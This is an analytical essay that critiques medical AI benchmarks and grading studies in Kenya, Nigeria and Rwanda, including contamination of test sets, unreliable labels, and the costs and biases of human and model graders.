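Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with the models' scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models. "Biomedical" marks models that developers had trained further on medical text.

| Model | US questions (MedQA) | African professors' questions |
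|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.1 | 73.8 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (biomedical) | 58.6 | 66.6 |
| JSL MedLlama 8B (biomedical) | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (biomedical) | 46.7 | 45.0 |

The paper concludes that models score clearly lower on the African questions than on the American ones. This is true of the strongest models, including GPT-4o, which scored nearly 9 points lower. But across the 29 models with both scores, the median gap was only 1.6 points, and 8 models did better on the African questions.

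Part of the gap is arithmetic. MedQA offers four options per question, while most AfriMed-QA questions offer five, so guessing pays less. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *n* options, its expected score is:

*k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

Llama 3 8B's score of 49.7% with four options is what it would get by answering 33% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessing at random on the rest. With five options, the same calculation gives 46.4%, slightly less than it actually scored, so the extra option could explain the whole gap between its two scores. The extra option would lower GPT-4o's score by less than one point.

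The other 8 points are more likely to come from GPT-4o's American score being too high than from a lack of local knowledge. MedQA has been public for years, and *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of how models handle medical questions, warns that public tests probably end up in the training data of large models. Differences in difficulty and errors in the answer key may also contribute. If only 16% of the questions need local knowledge, GPT-4o would have to score about 50 points lower on those than on the rest to account for the 8 points. But clinicians gave its multiple-choice answers an average of 4.72 out of 5 for correctness, and 4.76 on the questions they thought needed African expertise.

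The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 70% for South Africa, but on only 54 questions, all paediatric, so the true figure could be between about 58% and 82%. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that Nigeria's score was low because many of its questions were in obstetrics, pathology and other specialties that models found hard. But more than half of Kenya's questions were in obstetrics and surgery, and GPT-4o scored highest on Kenya's questions. The Nigerian professors may have set harder exams.

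Models did best in fields such as rheumatology, kidney disease and hormone disorders. They did worse in surgery, paediatrics, infectious disease and obstetrics, which account for much of the work of an African district hospital.

The small models' results are the most useful finding for a clinic with a poor connection. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) scored between 40% and 60%. Extra medical training often lowered scores. OpenBioLLM 70B scored 7 points below the general Llama 3 70B, although JSL MedLlama 8B scored 10 points above Llama 3 8B.

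Newer models score higher. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese medical model, reports 85.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.7% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. It also gives GPT-4o 82.5%, about 3 points above the original result, so the real progress is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did 7 points better on the American questions. All of these models have been superseded, but the test remains in use. *CLEAR* (2026), which presents a method for weighing medical evidence from several sources, included it in September 2026.

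### Why lay raters preferred the models

Multiple-choice scores measure whether a model picks the right letter, but patients don't ask multiple-choice questions. The project therefore also asked 379 people to rate written answers. They included 58 clinicians whose credentials it had checked, and the group gave 37,435 ratings in total. Raters did not know whether a person or a model had written an answer.

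The 321 lay raters consistently preferred the models' answers to the consumer questions over the clinicians'. They found the models' longer answers more complete and informative. The clinicians wrote briefly. For example, when asked which foods to avoid with a suspected stomach ulcer, one listed only spicy dishes, citrus fruit and tomatoes.

The project had told lay raters to judge relevance, helpfulness and local context, but not correctness, so their preference is not evidence that the models were right. The models did badly on local context, with average scores from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5, while their scores for relevance were mostly above 4. Some of the consumer questions may have had no local context to reflect. Still, the raters evidently preferred answers that they themselves judged to have little to do with Africa. A longer answer about the ulcer might recommend a breath test for the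 bacterium that causes many ulcers, and a lay rater would have no way of knowing whether any nearby clinic offers one.

The clinicians did rate correctness, and they too rated most models above people. On the short-answer questions, human answers averaged 4.44 out of 5 and GPT-4o's averaged 4.64. The highest average, 4.75, went to Mistral 7B, a small model that got only about half of the professors' multiple-choice questions right. Either the short-answer questions were much easier or the clinicians were rewarding fluent text, and either way the ratings are a poor guide to which model is safer. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports that doctors rated models above local clinicians in Rwanda, which raises the same question.

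### After Google trained MedGemma on the questions

In May 2025 Google released MedGemma, a family of medical models that anyone can download and run. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,003 AfriMed-QA examples among the training data. Google had a larger model answer them and trained MedGemma to imitate its answers. It also had the larger model write about 200,000 new questions, each time showing it five questions drawn at random from AfriMed-QA and six other collections.

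A model can answer a question it was trained on by recalling the answer, so those 1,003 questions are no longer a reliable test of MedGemma. Google tested it on 25 others. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the larger text-only version scored 84% (21 correct) and the general model it was built on scored 72% (18 correct). With so few questions, the true figure behind the 84% could be anything from about 65% to 94%. The smallest version beat its general counterpart by one question. Mercy Asiedu, a Google researcher and senior author of the AfriMed-QA paper, told Georgia Tech that MedGemma "improves performance in African contexts", but three extra correct answers are very weak evidence for that.

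Google broke no rule by training on these questions. The AfriMed-QA paper recommends them for both testing and training, and training on them may well make a model more useful to African patients. But a question used to train a model can't also fairly test it. The MedGemma report states which questions Google used for each purpose, but other developers may not disclose this. Olatunji and colleagues argued that the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o could not come from memorised answers, because the questions were new. That argument doesn't cover models trained after the questions went online, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. *CLEAR* points out that models that search the web may also find the test question itself during the exam.

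Clinicians therefore have to keep writing new questions. Measuring an accuracy of around 85% to within two percentage points takes about 1,225 questions, by the formula used earlier for error rates. If writing and checking each one takes half an hour, the set would take about 610 hours, a little over a third of one clinician's full-time year. At the project's rates, it would cost between $3,000 and $61,000. Even Malawi could spare those hours, but the set would need replacing once developers had trained on it. Intron Health's *AfriHealth-QA* has already added 7,289 questions, which are also online.

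Keeping a question set secret keeps it useful as a test for longer, but not indefinitely. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing one means sending the questions to the company that built it.

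## Kenyan and Nigerian tests built on treatment guidelines

A national treatment guideline answers many of the questions a test writer would ask a local reviewer, such as which test a feverish child needs, which drug comes first and when to refer. If every question in a test comes from a passage in the guideline, the reviewer can check each answer against that passage instead of working it out from memory. If software wrote the drafts and a clinician needed five minutes to check each one, a set of 1,225 questions would take about 100 hours instead of 610. When the ministry revised a page, the clinician would only have to recheck the questions drawn from it.

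### From a guideline page to a test question

The Kenyan team that criticised HealthBench proposed a method of this kind in July 2025. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, wrote questions for Kenya's dispensaries and health centres (Level 2 and Level 3 facilities). They digitised the national guidelines, cut the text into short passages and indexed the passages by meaning, so that a search for "hot child, no cough" could find a passage headed "fever in children under five".

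They gave the retrieved passages to Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, a small Google model, which used them to write patient scenarios, multiple-choice questions and answers with reasons, in English and Swahili. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. From a passage on malaria testing, the model might write the case of the three-year-old at the dispensary, offer four possible next steps, mark the malaria test as correct and cite the passage as the reason.

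Alama Health QA has thousands of questions on common outpatient conditions. Kenyan physicians helped create and refine the questions, and experts then checked them in a blinded review for accuracy, clarity and cultural fit.

The clinicians' check still matters because an error early in the process can look like a correct answer later. If the software shifts a row in a dosing table, the passage may list the 20 kg dose for a 10 kg child. The model will then write a question whose answer matches the faulty passage. A reviewer will catch this only if she knows the dose or opens the original page.

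Nine of the sixteen authors belong to the Kenya Medical Association, so the project had plenty of doctors. Doctors can confirm that a question agrees with the guideline, but a dispensary nurse is better placed to notice that it depends on having a thermometer, a scale and twenty free minutes.

Besides accuracy, Mutisya and colleagues propose measuring whether a model spots a rare disease among common ones, follows the steps of a decision in order and adapts to the setting. They report "significant performance gaps" on local scenarios, which they consider consistent with models' lower scores on African medical questions. The AfriMed-QA results support this only weakly, because the typical gap was small.

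### Nurses' questions and doctors' answers

A separate Kenyan project started from nurses' questions. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 cases. The Gates Foundation funded the study, according to its preprint.

| Task | Who did it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
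| Writing the cases | 145 nurses in Kiambu, Kakamega and Uasin Gishu counties | 7,606 cases |
| Answering as clinicians | 51 doctors, 27 of them with less than a year's experience | Usable answers to 5,107 cases |
| Answering as models | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, in July and August 2025 | 507 cases each |
| Grading | Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of practice in Kenya | 507 cases |

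The 507 cases are a random sample of the 5,107, with up to 46 from each of twelve areas of nursing, such as child health and emergencies. The doctors answered by hand during a workshop and took 10 to 15 minutes over each case. They first rejected cases they considered incomplete, non-clinical or otherwise unsuitable. This screening was sensible for a medical test, but it may have removed some of the most local questions, such as what to do when a family can't pay for transport.

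Two family physicians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 in each of eleven areas, and a higher score is always better. The table shows average scores for seven of these areas.

| Area | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines and evidence | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| No critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
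| Little harm possible | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Suits the region, culture and resources | 4.33 | Up to 4.86 |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The models' lead is large, but the two groups had different tasks. The doctors were advising a nurse whom they assumed to be competent, and their median answer was 100 words. The models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate, and their median answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. As on HealthBench Professional, a short answer could lose points for omissions and still be safe. Mwaniki and colleagues accept that the tasks weren't equivalent and that some low scores may reflect sensible adjustments to drug supplies and patients' costs. The doctors did worst on omissions, and suitability for the setting was among their strongest areas.

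The graders often disagreed. The study measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Across the eleven areas, kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. The low values are partly due to how kappa is calculated. When nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, kappa can be close to zero even if the graders are seldom more than a point apart. This explanation fits the models' answers, which scored high, better than the doctors' answers, which got middling scores.

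Fatigue may have contributed too. If the six physicians shared the work equally, each read about 1,000 answers in under four weeks, or about 50 per working day, and gave every answer eleven scores. A rubric that quoted the relevant guideline passage for each case would leave the physicians less to decide, although it couldn't settle every question the nurses asked.

The doctors' pay came to $25,077, or about $4.90 for each of the 5,107 usable answers. The study reports $3.35 per case because it divides by all 7,606 cases. An answer from any of the three models with itemised prices cost less than two cents. None of these figures includes the six graders' time, which is the scarcer resource for local review.

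### Fever triage in Nigeria

Triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, suits a guideline-based test because it has few possible answers. For *IyàwóBench*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 200 fictional fever cases from summary statistics on 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State. For each case, the model must choose emergency referral within an hour, referral the same day, or treatment at the health centre. The correct choices draw on WHO guidelines for childhood illness and malaria, an international sepsis guideline and Nigeria's standard treatment guidelines.

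In the preprint's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 67.5% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, in 39.0%. Both received the same prompt, which named the WHO guidelines but didn't include their text, so the 28.5-point difference shows that a large model did better than a small one. It doesn't support the preprint's conclusion that "clinically engineered systems with embedded WHO guidelines" beat general-purpose models by up to 28.5 points.

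*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool in Nairobi clinics that has summaries of Kenyan guidelines in its prompt. Testing whether such text helps would require running the same model with and without it. *MAM-AI* (2026) reports this comparison for a small model in an on-device system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. On a Kenyan test, better search raised the share of relevant passages from 27% to 40%, but the answers still contained only about an eighth of the key facts, compared with 18% when the model had no passages. Guideline text may be of little use to a model small enough to run offline.

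The first version of IyàwóBench also has a safety score, the share of emergencies that a model doesn't keep at the health centre. All six models scored 100%, including two that almost never gave a readable decision. Their answers contained clinical reasoning but none of the three permitted choices, and the score counted a missing decision as safe. The limit of 150 tokens (roughly 110 words) may have cut the answers off before they reached a decision.

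In July, *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on the same 200 cases and added measures of excess referral, or referrals of patients the health centre could have treated. The May column shows the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the July columns show the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Correct, May | Correct, July | Emergencies referred as emergencies, July | Mild cases kept at the centre, July |
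|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67.5% | 63.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% | 68.0% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 46.0% | 23% | 95.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B had a perfect safety score in both versions, yet it recommended same-day instead of immediate referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies, a delay that could be fatal for a child with bacterial meningitis.

Llama 3.3 70B gained 25 points between May and July and overtook Claude. The model and the cases were the same, so the gain must come mainly from the new prompt and a more lenient program for reading the answers. These changes made almost as much difference as the 28.5 points attributed to guidelines in the first version.

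### A model that catches every emergency

Gabriel and Olawuyi summarise excess referral in an "Escalation Bias Index", which is the share of emergencies that a model doesn't keep at the health centre minus the share of mild cases that it does keep there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.000 − 0.525 = 0.475, while a program that sends every patient to hospital scores 1.

A model can score near zero on the index and still make serious errors. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.05 despite delaying 77 emergencies. Choosing at random between hospital and health centre would also score about zero.

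Half of the 200 test cases are emergencies, far more than an ordinary clinic would see. The table uses Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates to calculate how many patients would be affected in a hypothetical week when a group of health centres sees 1,000 patients with fever and sends its referrals to one hospital. Of these patients, 20 are emergencies, 60 need hospital care the same day and 920 can be treated at a health centre.

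| What the patient needs | Patients | Sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referral | 20 | 20 |
| Referral the same day | 60 | 56, of whom 51 go as emergencies |
| Treatment at the health centre | 920 | 437 |
| Total | 1,000 | 513 |

The model misses no emergency, but the hospital receives 513 patients when only 80 needed to come, and the other patients' families have paid for an unnecessary journey. If the staff can see 120 referrals a week and take them in order of arrival, they will see only about 5 of the 20 emergencies that week. A nurse at the entrance could pick out the sickest patients, but she would be repeating the triage that the model was supposed to do.

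The rate for mild cases comes from only 40 patients, 19 of whom the model referred. The true rate could be between about 33% and 63%. Even at 33%, the hospital would receive about 380 patients, more than three times as many as it could see. The error rates might also change in a real clinic, where the staff would overrule some of the referrals.

### Who checked the Nigerian cases

Gabriel and colleagues report that one author decided the correct triage level for every case and that no physician panel checked the decisions. That author founded the company behind Iyawo, a triage tool that uses Claude Sonnet, the model that ranked first in May. The July version uses the same cases and calls their labels "expert triage".

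At least one label looks doubtful. The test labels all 20 cases of ordinary pneumonia for same-day referral, but WHO's chart booklet for young children, one of the test's sources, recommends an oral antibiotic at the clinic. Some of the patients may be adults, or Nigeria's guideline may be stricter. If neither is true, a model that follows WHO's advice is wrongly marked down. The cases are public, so other clinicians could settle such doubts quickly. Two Nigerian clinicians who each spent three minutes on every case would need a total of 20 hours.

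Both papers are preprints, posted before peer review, and contain errors that a reviewer should have caught. The May version lists 47 cases of uncomplicated malaria, all for treatment at the centre, but counts only 40 cases for treatment there in total. The July version describes Llama 3.3 70B as systematically downgrading emergencies, although the model referred all 100 emergency cases as emergencies. It also gives Llama the lowest average error cost in a typical Nigerian setting, at 1.86 per patient against Claude's 1.91. Applying the paper's cost table to its counts gives about 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama and 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude, which reverses the order.

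The company's claims about its tool need similar caution. Gabriel and Olawuyi say it handles 60,000 patient visits a day at 50 health centres, or 1,200 per centre, but the first version recorded 1,200 visits at 19 centres in two weeks. The counts behind the worked example are safer to use because they are consistent with the accuracy the paper reports, but they still depend on one person's labels.

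Results in a preprint can still be reliable. The study of the 507 Kenyan cases also began as a preprint, and its headline scores were the same in the journal version. The better reason to trust it is that six experienced physicians graded the answers and the paper reported how much they disagreed.

### Naming a guideline and following it

A nurse can also use a guideline to check a model's advice, provided the model tells her where to look. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (March 2026), Tan, Dai and colleagues tested whether models could do this. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a conversation around each one. Eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, then had to identify the recommendation in the conversation and name the guideline it came from. In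 a separate task, each model wrote the clinician's next reply, and a model grader checked whether the reply followed the recommendation.

The models identified between 71% and 90% of the recommendations but named the right title for only 4% to 30%, with GPT-5 highest at 29.7%. No model exceeded 60% for any country, region or institution. The models' replies followed the recommendation in 22% to 63% of cases, and GPT-5's did so most often. GPT-5 followed 61% of the recommendations where an error could kill or disable a patient within days.

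A nurse who gets a guideline's title from a model's memory can't count on finding the document. The advice may still be right even if the title is wrong, and a tool that looks up guidelines while it answers might name them more reliably. The guidelines in the test came from nine countries and regions, none of them in Africa or South Asia, and from two international bodies. Most models did best on titles from Britain, the United States and WHO. Four of the eight couldn't name a single title from a small European society for digestive disorders. Kenyan ministry documents are probably also rare in the models' training data, so the models may get their titles wrong too, but the test didn't include any.

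Tan and colleagues had 56 clinicians check parts of the process. The model grader's agreement with them ranged from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the task. That is higher than the Kenyan family physicians' agreement with each other, but the clinicians here had an easier job. Using a guideline meant they only had to compare a reply with one written recommendation, which required less judgement.

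The grader could still be too lenient. One guideline recommended a particular drug for a rare eye cancer, and the grader accepted a reply that named only the general class of treatment, "immunotherapy". If it accepted "an antimalarial" in the same way, it would miss the error that a Kenyan reviewer most needs to find.

Google researchers Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) took the approach further in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, using *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference that clinicians consult at work. Software turned 436 of its articles into lists of criteria and into decision trees, which branch on factors such as severity, other illnesses and whether the first treatment worked. The software then wrote a patient case for each path and checked the case against the article. A Gemini model graded replies on a four-point scale from "major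 deviation" to "adherent". The researchers had adjusted the model's instructions to match physicians' ratings on 200 cases.

The US edition of *BMJ Best Practice* follows American guidelines. The International edition draws on American, British, European and Australasian guidelines, among others, and relies mainly on British and European ones for some topics. Because these guidelines come mostly from rich countries, neither edition describes what a dispensary in western Kenya can do.

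The method would be more useful to Kenya than the present test. The software compared the two editions of 82 articles, looked for real differences in treatment and wrote 731 cases about them, or roughly nine per article. If it compared Kenya's national guideline with the US edition, it could list the treatment questions that a model trained mostly on American text is likely to get wrong, and local clinicians could spend their time on those.

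Nine primary care physicians also answered the 200 cases. The share of their plans that got the top grade rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after they saw an AI's recommendations, mainly because the plans left out less.

### Old editions, missing cases and empty shelves

Guidelines can go out of date because years may pass between editions. Software can handle much of this problem if every question links to a dated page. *MedGuideX* (2026), which trains models on guidelines, uses only the latest version of each document. It also uses only American sources, because recommendations vary between countries. A ministry official could flag a new edition without taking a clinician out of a clinic. Practising clinicians are needed mainly when practice changes before the guideline does, for example after a circular about a new first-line drug.

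Kaul and Khurshid point out that guidelines don't usually offer an alternative for patients who don't follow the treatment, such as a child whose mother stops the antimalarial after one day because the fever has gone. For questions that guidelines don't cover, *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) gives models published reports of individual cases. A specialist anywhere could judge whether such a report fits a rare disease, but someone who has worked in a dispensary is needed to judge whether one could carry out the treatment.

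Advice can also follow the guideline and still do harm. In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. The tool's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of the records, but the physicians found actively harmful recommendations.

Drug shortages are the hardest gap to fill from a document. If someone keeps stock records current, a model could use them to detect that the dispensary has no first-line antimalarial. The nurse might then use another drug, send the mother to a private pharmacy or refer the child. The right choice depends on the price, the distance and how sick the child is, but all three would count as errors under a rubric drawn strictly from the guideline. Only a clinician who works in such a place can judge which one should earn the points.

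## Rwanda, where clinicians were paid to grade AI answers

In Rwanda, Samuel Rutunda and colleagues tested language models on questions from community health workers, who have much less training than nurses. They published the results in *Nature Health* in February 2026, as *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. They also published what they paid clinicians at each step, so one can estimate what local review would cost for a whole country. The two lead authors work at Digital Umuganda, a technology company in Kigali, and PATH, a global health nonprofit. The Gates Foundation funded the study.

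### From a voice recording to a grade

The Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which runs health programmes for the ministry, chose 101 community health workers in four districts. According to PATH's *Designing Trust*, a guide to building such tests, the centre had already handed out smartphones there. In December 2024 the workers spent a day learning to describe a case in a fixed order: what is happening, the patient's history, their own assessment and what they want to know. Over the next three weeks they recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda. The project covered their phones and travel but didn't pay them for their time.

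Six nurses listened to the recordings and rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, incomplete or too vague to answer, which left 5,609. They didn't record their reasons, so nobody can tell how many of the rejected questions were difficult local cases and how many were bad recordings. About a fifth of the accepted questions (1,133) were about malaria, a topic Rajkomar and colleagues had found very rarely in public tests.

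Linguists corrected the transcripts and the English translations. Then 14 general practitioners with two to five years of experience and six senior nurses with at least five years answered 5,422 of the questions. Five models answered the same 5,422: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron 70B, an open medical model. Newer models have since superseded all five.

Rutunda and colleagues drew 524 questions at random, 416 to be graded in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Six doctors worked in two groups of three, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. The evaluators independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, without being told who had written it. If their scores differed by more than one point, they met to discuss the answer. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the evaluators could not settle their differences, leaving 506.

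### The scores, and the scale for local context

The table shows average scores across all 11 scales for the questions in English. The figure for general practitioners is Gemini's average minus its reported lead over them.

| Who answered | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron 70B | 3.99 |
| General practitioners | About 3.7 |

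Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, and every model scored higher than the clinicians on every scale. The models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians, except for Meditron, which produced nothing usable. The clinicians did worst on family planning, where the general practitioners averaged 3.42 and the nurses 3.24. Gemini averaged at least 4.32 on every topic.

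One scale measured whether an answer took account of regional, cultural and resource-specific factors in Rwanda. The article plots these scores in a chart but doesn't give the averages in its text. It does report that Gemini's lead over the general practitioners ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 points across the 11 scales, so its lead on local context is within that range. In the Kenyan study of nurses' questions, the best model led the doctors by 0.53 points on a similar scale, much less than its lead on omissions.

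### Do the models know Rwanda better than its clinicians?

The models may not know local practice better than Rwandan clinicians do. In an example that Rutunda and colleagues print with the article, a clinician gives a well-informed answer in one paragraph. During a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi, a 52-year-old woman who weighs 38 kg has begun to speak loudly. The community health worker has taken her somewhere quiet and asks what else to do. The clinician replies that the woman may have post-traumatic stress disorder and needs a psychiatrist.

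Gemini's reply is several times longer. It describes breathing exercises, warns against asking about the genocide and suggests checking whether the woman has enough to eat. A section on Rwanda mentions the commemoration, the community courts that tried genocide suspects, and traditional healing.

Gemini's answer would be more useful to someone sitting beside the woman, but most of its local content is general knowledge about Rwanda. It includes advice for the health worker to find out which services exist nearby, and it uses *Ibitaro Nto*, roughly "small hospitals", for health centres, when the usual term is *ikigo nderabuzima*. A nurse from the district might have known which health centre has someone trained in mental health, and on which days, but neither answer includes such details.

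The clinicians' short answers hurt their scores. The general practitioners averaged 3.38 and the nurses 3.28 for including important information, compared with about 4.0 for avoiding irrelevant content. They had reason to be brief because the project paid them per answer and they were to stop once the group had reached 5,000 answers. Like the Kenyan doctors, they may also have left out what they expected the reader to know.

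Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gemini led by at least 0.38 points even in the grades for irrelevant content, where short answers ought to do well. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same grades in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* and found the doctors favoured longer answers only slightly.

The choice of graders is a bigger concern. The director of clinical services at Butaro hospital recruited both the general practitioners who wrote answers and the doctors who graded them, and another Butaro doctor recruited the nurses. The hospital is in Burera, which is not one of the four districts the questions came from. The graders were local, unlike many of the physicians behind HealthBench, but people who share a workplace may share habits and blind spots.

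The article describes the graders as senior doctors. Williams and colleagues report that all six were general practitioners, four with three years of experience, one with four and one with five. So they had about as much experience as the general practitioners whose answers they graded, and no more than the senior nurses.

Hospital doctors may also misjudge what a community health worker in a village can do. In Rwanda, these workers follow a national decision chart and treat a limited number of common conditions. None of the 11 scales specifically measured whether the advice stayed within that role, so an answer that recommended a drug only a health centre can give might still have scored well.

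Discarding the 18 questions can't have changed the result much. Even if the general practitioners had beaten Gemini by the maximum of four points on all of them, its lead would only have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.66. But questions on which two Rwandan doctors can't agree may be the ones where local practice is least clear, and so the most useful to study. The project also didn't record how discussion changed the scores on the remaining questions, so it is unknown how much the doctors disagreed at first. Even after discussion, the average kappa between pairs of doctors was only 0.32.

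Each case consisted of one question and one answer, with no follow-up. A general practitioner on the telephone would have asked whether the woman had slept, or whether this had happened before. Gemini's reply ended with a question about which resources the health worker had, which went unanswered. The grades also don't measure what happened to patients.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to actual care at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an AI's feedback. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients and judged both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. A physician who has examined the patient can notice when a plan fits the notes but is wrong for that patient.

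The Rwandan grades show only that doctors recruited through one hospital rated the models' written answers above those of their colleagues, including on a scale for local context. The study didn't test whether the models could correctly identify which drugs are in stock in Nyanza.

### What the project paid

| Task | Who did it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a question | Nurse | $0.48 |
| Correcting the transcript and translation | Linguist | $1.13 |
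| Answering a question | Senior nurse | $3.80 |
| Answering a question | General practitioner | $5.43 |
| Grading a "question–answer pair" | Doctor | $9.17 |
| Answering in English | Model | $0.0035 |
| Answering in Kinyarwanda | Model | $0.0044 |

Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' rates probably include a premium for consulting work, so a ministry that used its own staff might pay less. The models' prices cover only text generation. Kinyarwanda text costs more because the models break its words into more pieces, and developers charge by the piece.

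It isn't clear what the $9.17 paid for. Each question in English came with six answers, one from a clinician and five from models. The article also uses "question–answer pair" for the 506 questions, so the payment may have covered a doctor's grades for all six answers, at about $1.53 per answer. But Williams and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the first paper, give the price as $9.17 per response, six times as much.

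Two evaluators graded every answer, but neither paper specifies whether each of them received $9.17 or what the supervisor earned. Grading an answer twice cost about $1.50 if the two shared one payment for all six answers, or more than $18 if each received the full amount for every answer. Assuming the project paid both evaluators, the total for the 524 questions was about $9,600 at the lower rate and $56,000 at the higher one.

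The number of doctors who gave scores is also uncertain. The first paper describes four evaluators and two supervisors, while Williams and colleagues compare scores from six doctors. Both could be right if the doctors took turns supervising.

### One question a day from every community health worker

Rutunda and colleagues used the price to estimate the cost of checking AI advice nationwide. They assumed that Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would each ask one question every working day, and that a check would cost a tenth of what they had paid. With 240 working days a year, the sum is:

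60,000 × 240 × $0.917 ≈ $13.2 million a year

The table adds the full price and a sample of 1%, with one doctor checking each answer.

| Answers checked in a year | At a tenth of the price | At $9.17 |
|---|---|---|
| All 14.4 million | $13.2 million | $132 million |
| 1%, or 144,000 | $132,000 | $1.32 million |

The models could write all 14.4 million answers in Kinyarwanda for about $63,000. Checking them at full price would cost about 2,000 times as much, and even at five minutes per answer, the checking would take about 700 doctors working full time.

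The number of community health workers is roughly right. The Borgen Project, an advocacy group, cites a government count of about 58,000, although the GBD density implies closer to 48,000. The estimate depends much more on the price of grading. If $9.17 covered six answers, checking every answer would cost about $22 million a year, and checking the 1% sample would cost $220,000. Paying a second doctor to grade each answer would double any of these costs.

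*AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study*, another Borgen Project article, cites a World Bank analysis that puts government and donor health funding in low-income countries at about $17 per person a year. For a country of 14 million people, that comes to $238 million. Checking every answer at full price would take more than half of that amount.

Rutunda and colleagues conclude that human grading isn't a sustainable way to oversee AI in everyday use, and they call for automated evaluation. Their calculation supports this conclusion if every answer has to be checked, but it is a much weaker argument against sampling. Two doctors could each grade a sample of 460 answers, enough to estimate a 5% error rate fairly closely. This would cost $8,400 in total at full price. A separate estimate for each of Rwanda's 30 districts would cost about $250,000, far less than the 1% sample with two graders.

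A serious limitation of sampling is that it measures how often answers are dangerous without stopping those answers from reaching patients. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, 14.4 million answers a year would include 14,400 dangerous ones. To stop them, something has to check each answer before the community health worker acts on it, and only software could do that at such a volume.

### Model graders against the doctors

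In July 2026, Williams and colleagues tested whether AI models could grade answers as the doctors had. They gave five models from 2025 the doctors' rubric, four examples of human scores and about 3,000 answers from the first study. They counted a model as equivalent to the doctors on a given scale if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Grader | Scales on which it matched the doctors, out of 11 | Main tendency |
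|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 scales |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 scales |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |
| Best weighted combination | 5 | Mixed |

The combination was a weighted average of scores from Claude, Gemini and MedGemma. Its weights were based on the same doctors' grades it was then compared with, so it might match doctors' grades on fewer scales when scoring new answers.

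All the AI graders failed on demographic bias, meaning unfairness by age, sex, ethnicity or wealth. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the doctors found some answers biased. They didn't do this when grading local context. Most of them also favoured long answers much more than the doctors did. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 2.6 with Claude, 3.4 with Gemini and 1.2 with the doctors. A developer who tuned a medical model to score well with such a grader could end up with one that gives very long answers to someone reading on a phone in a village.

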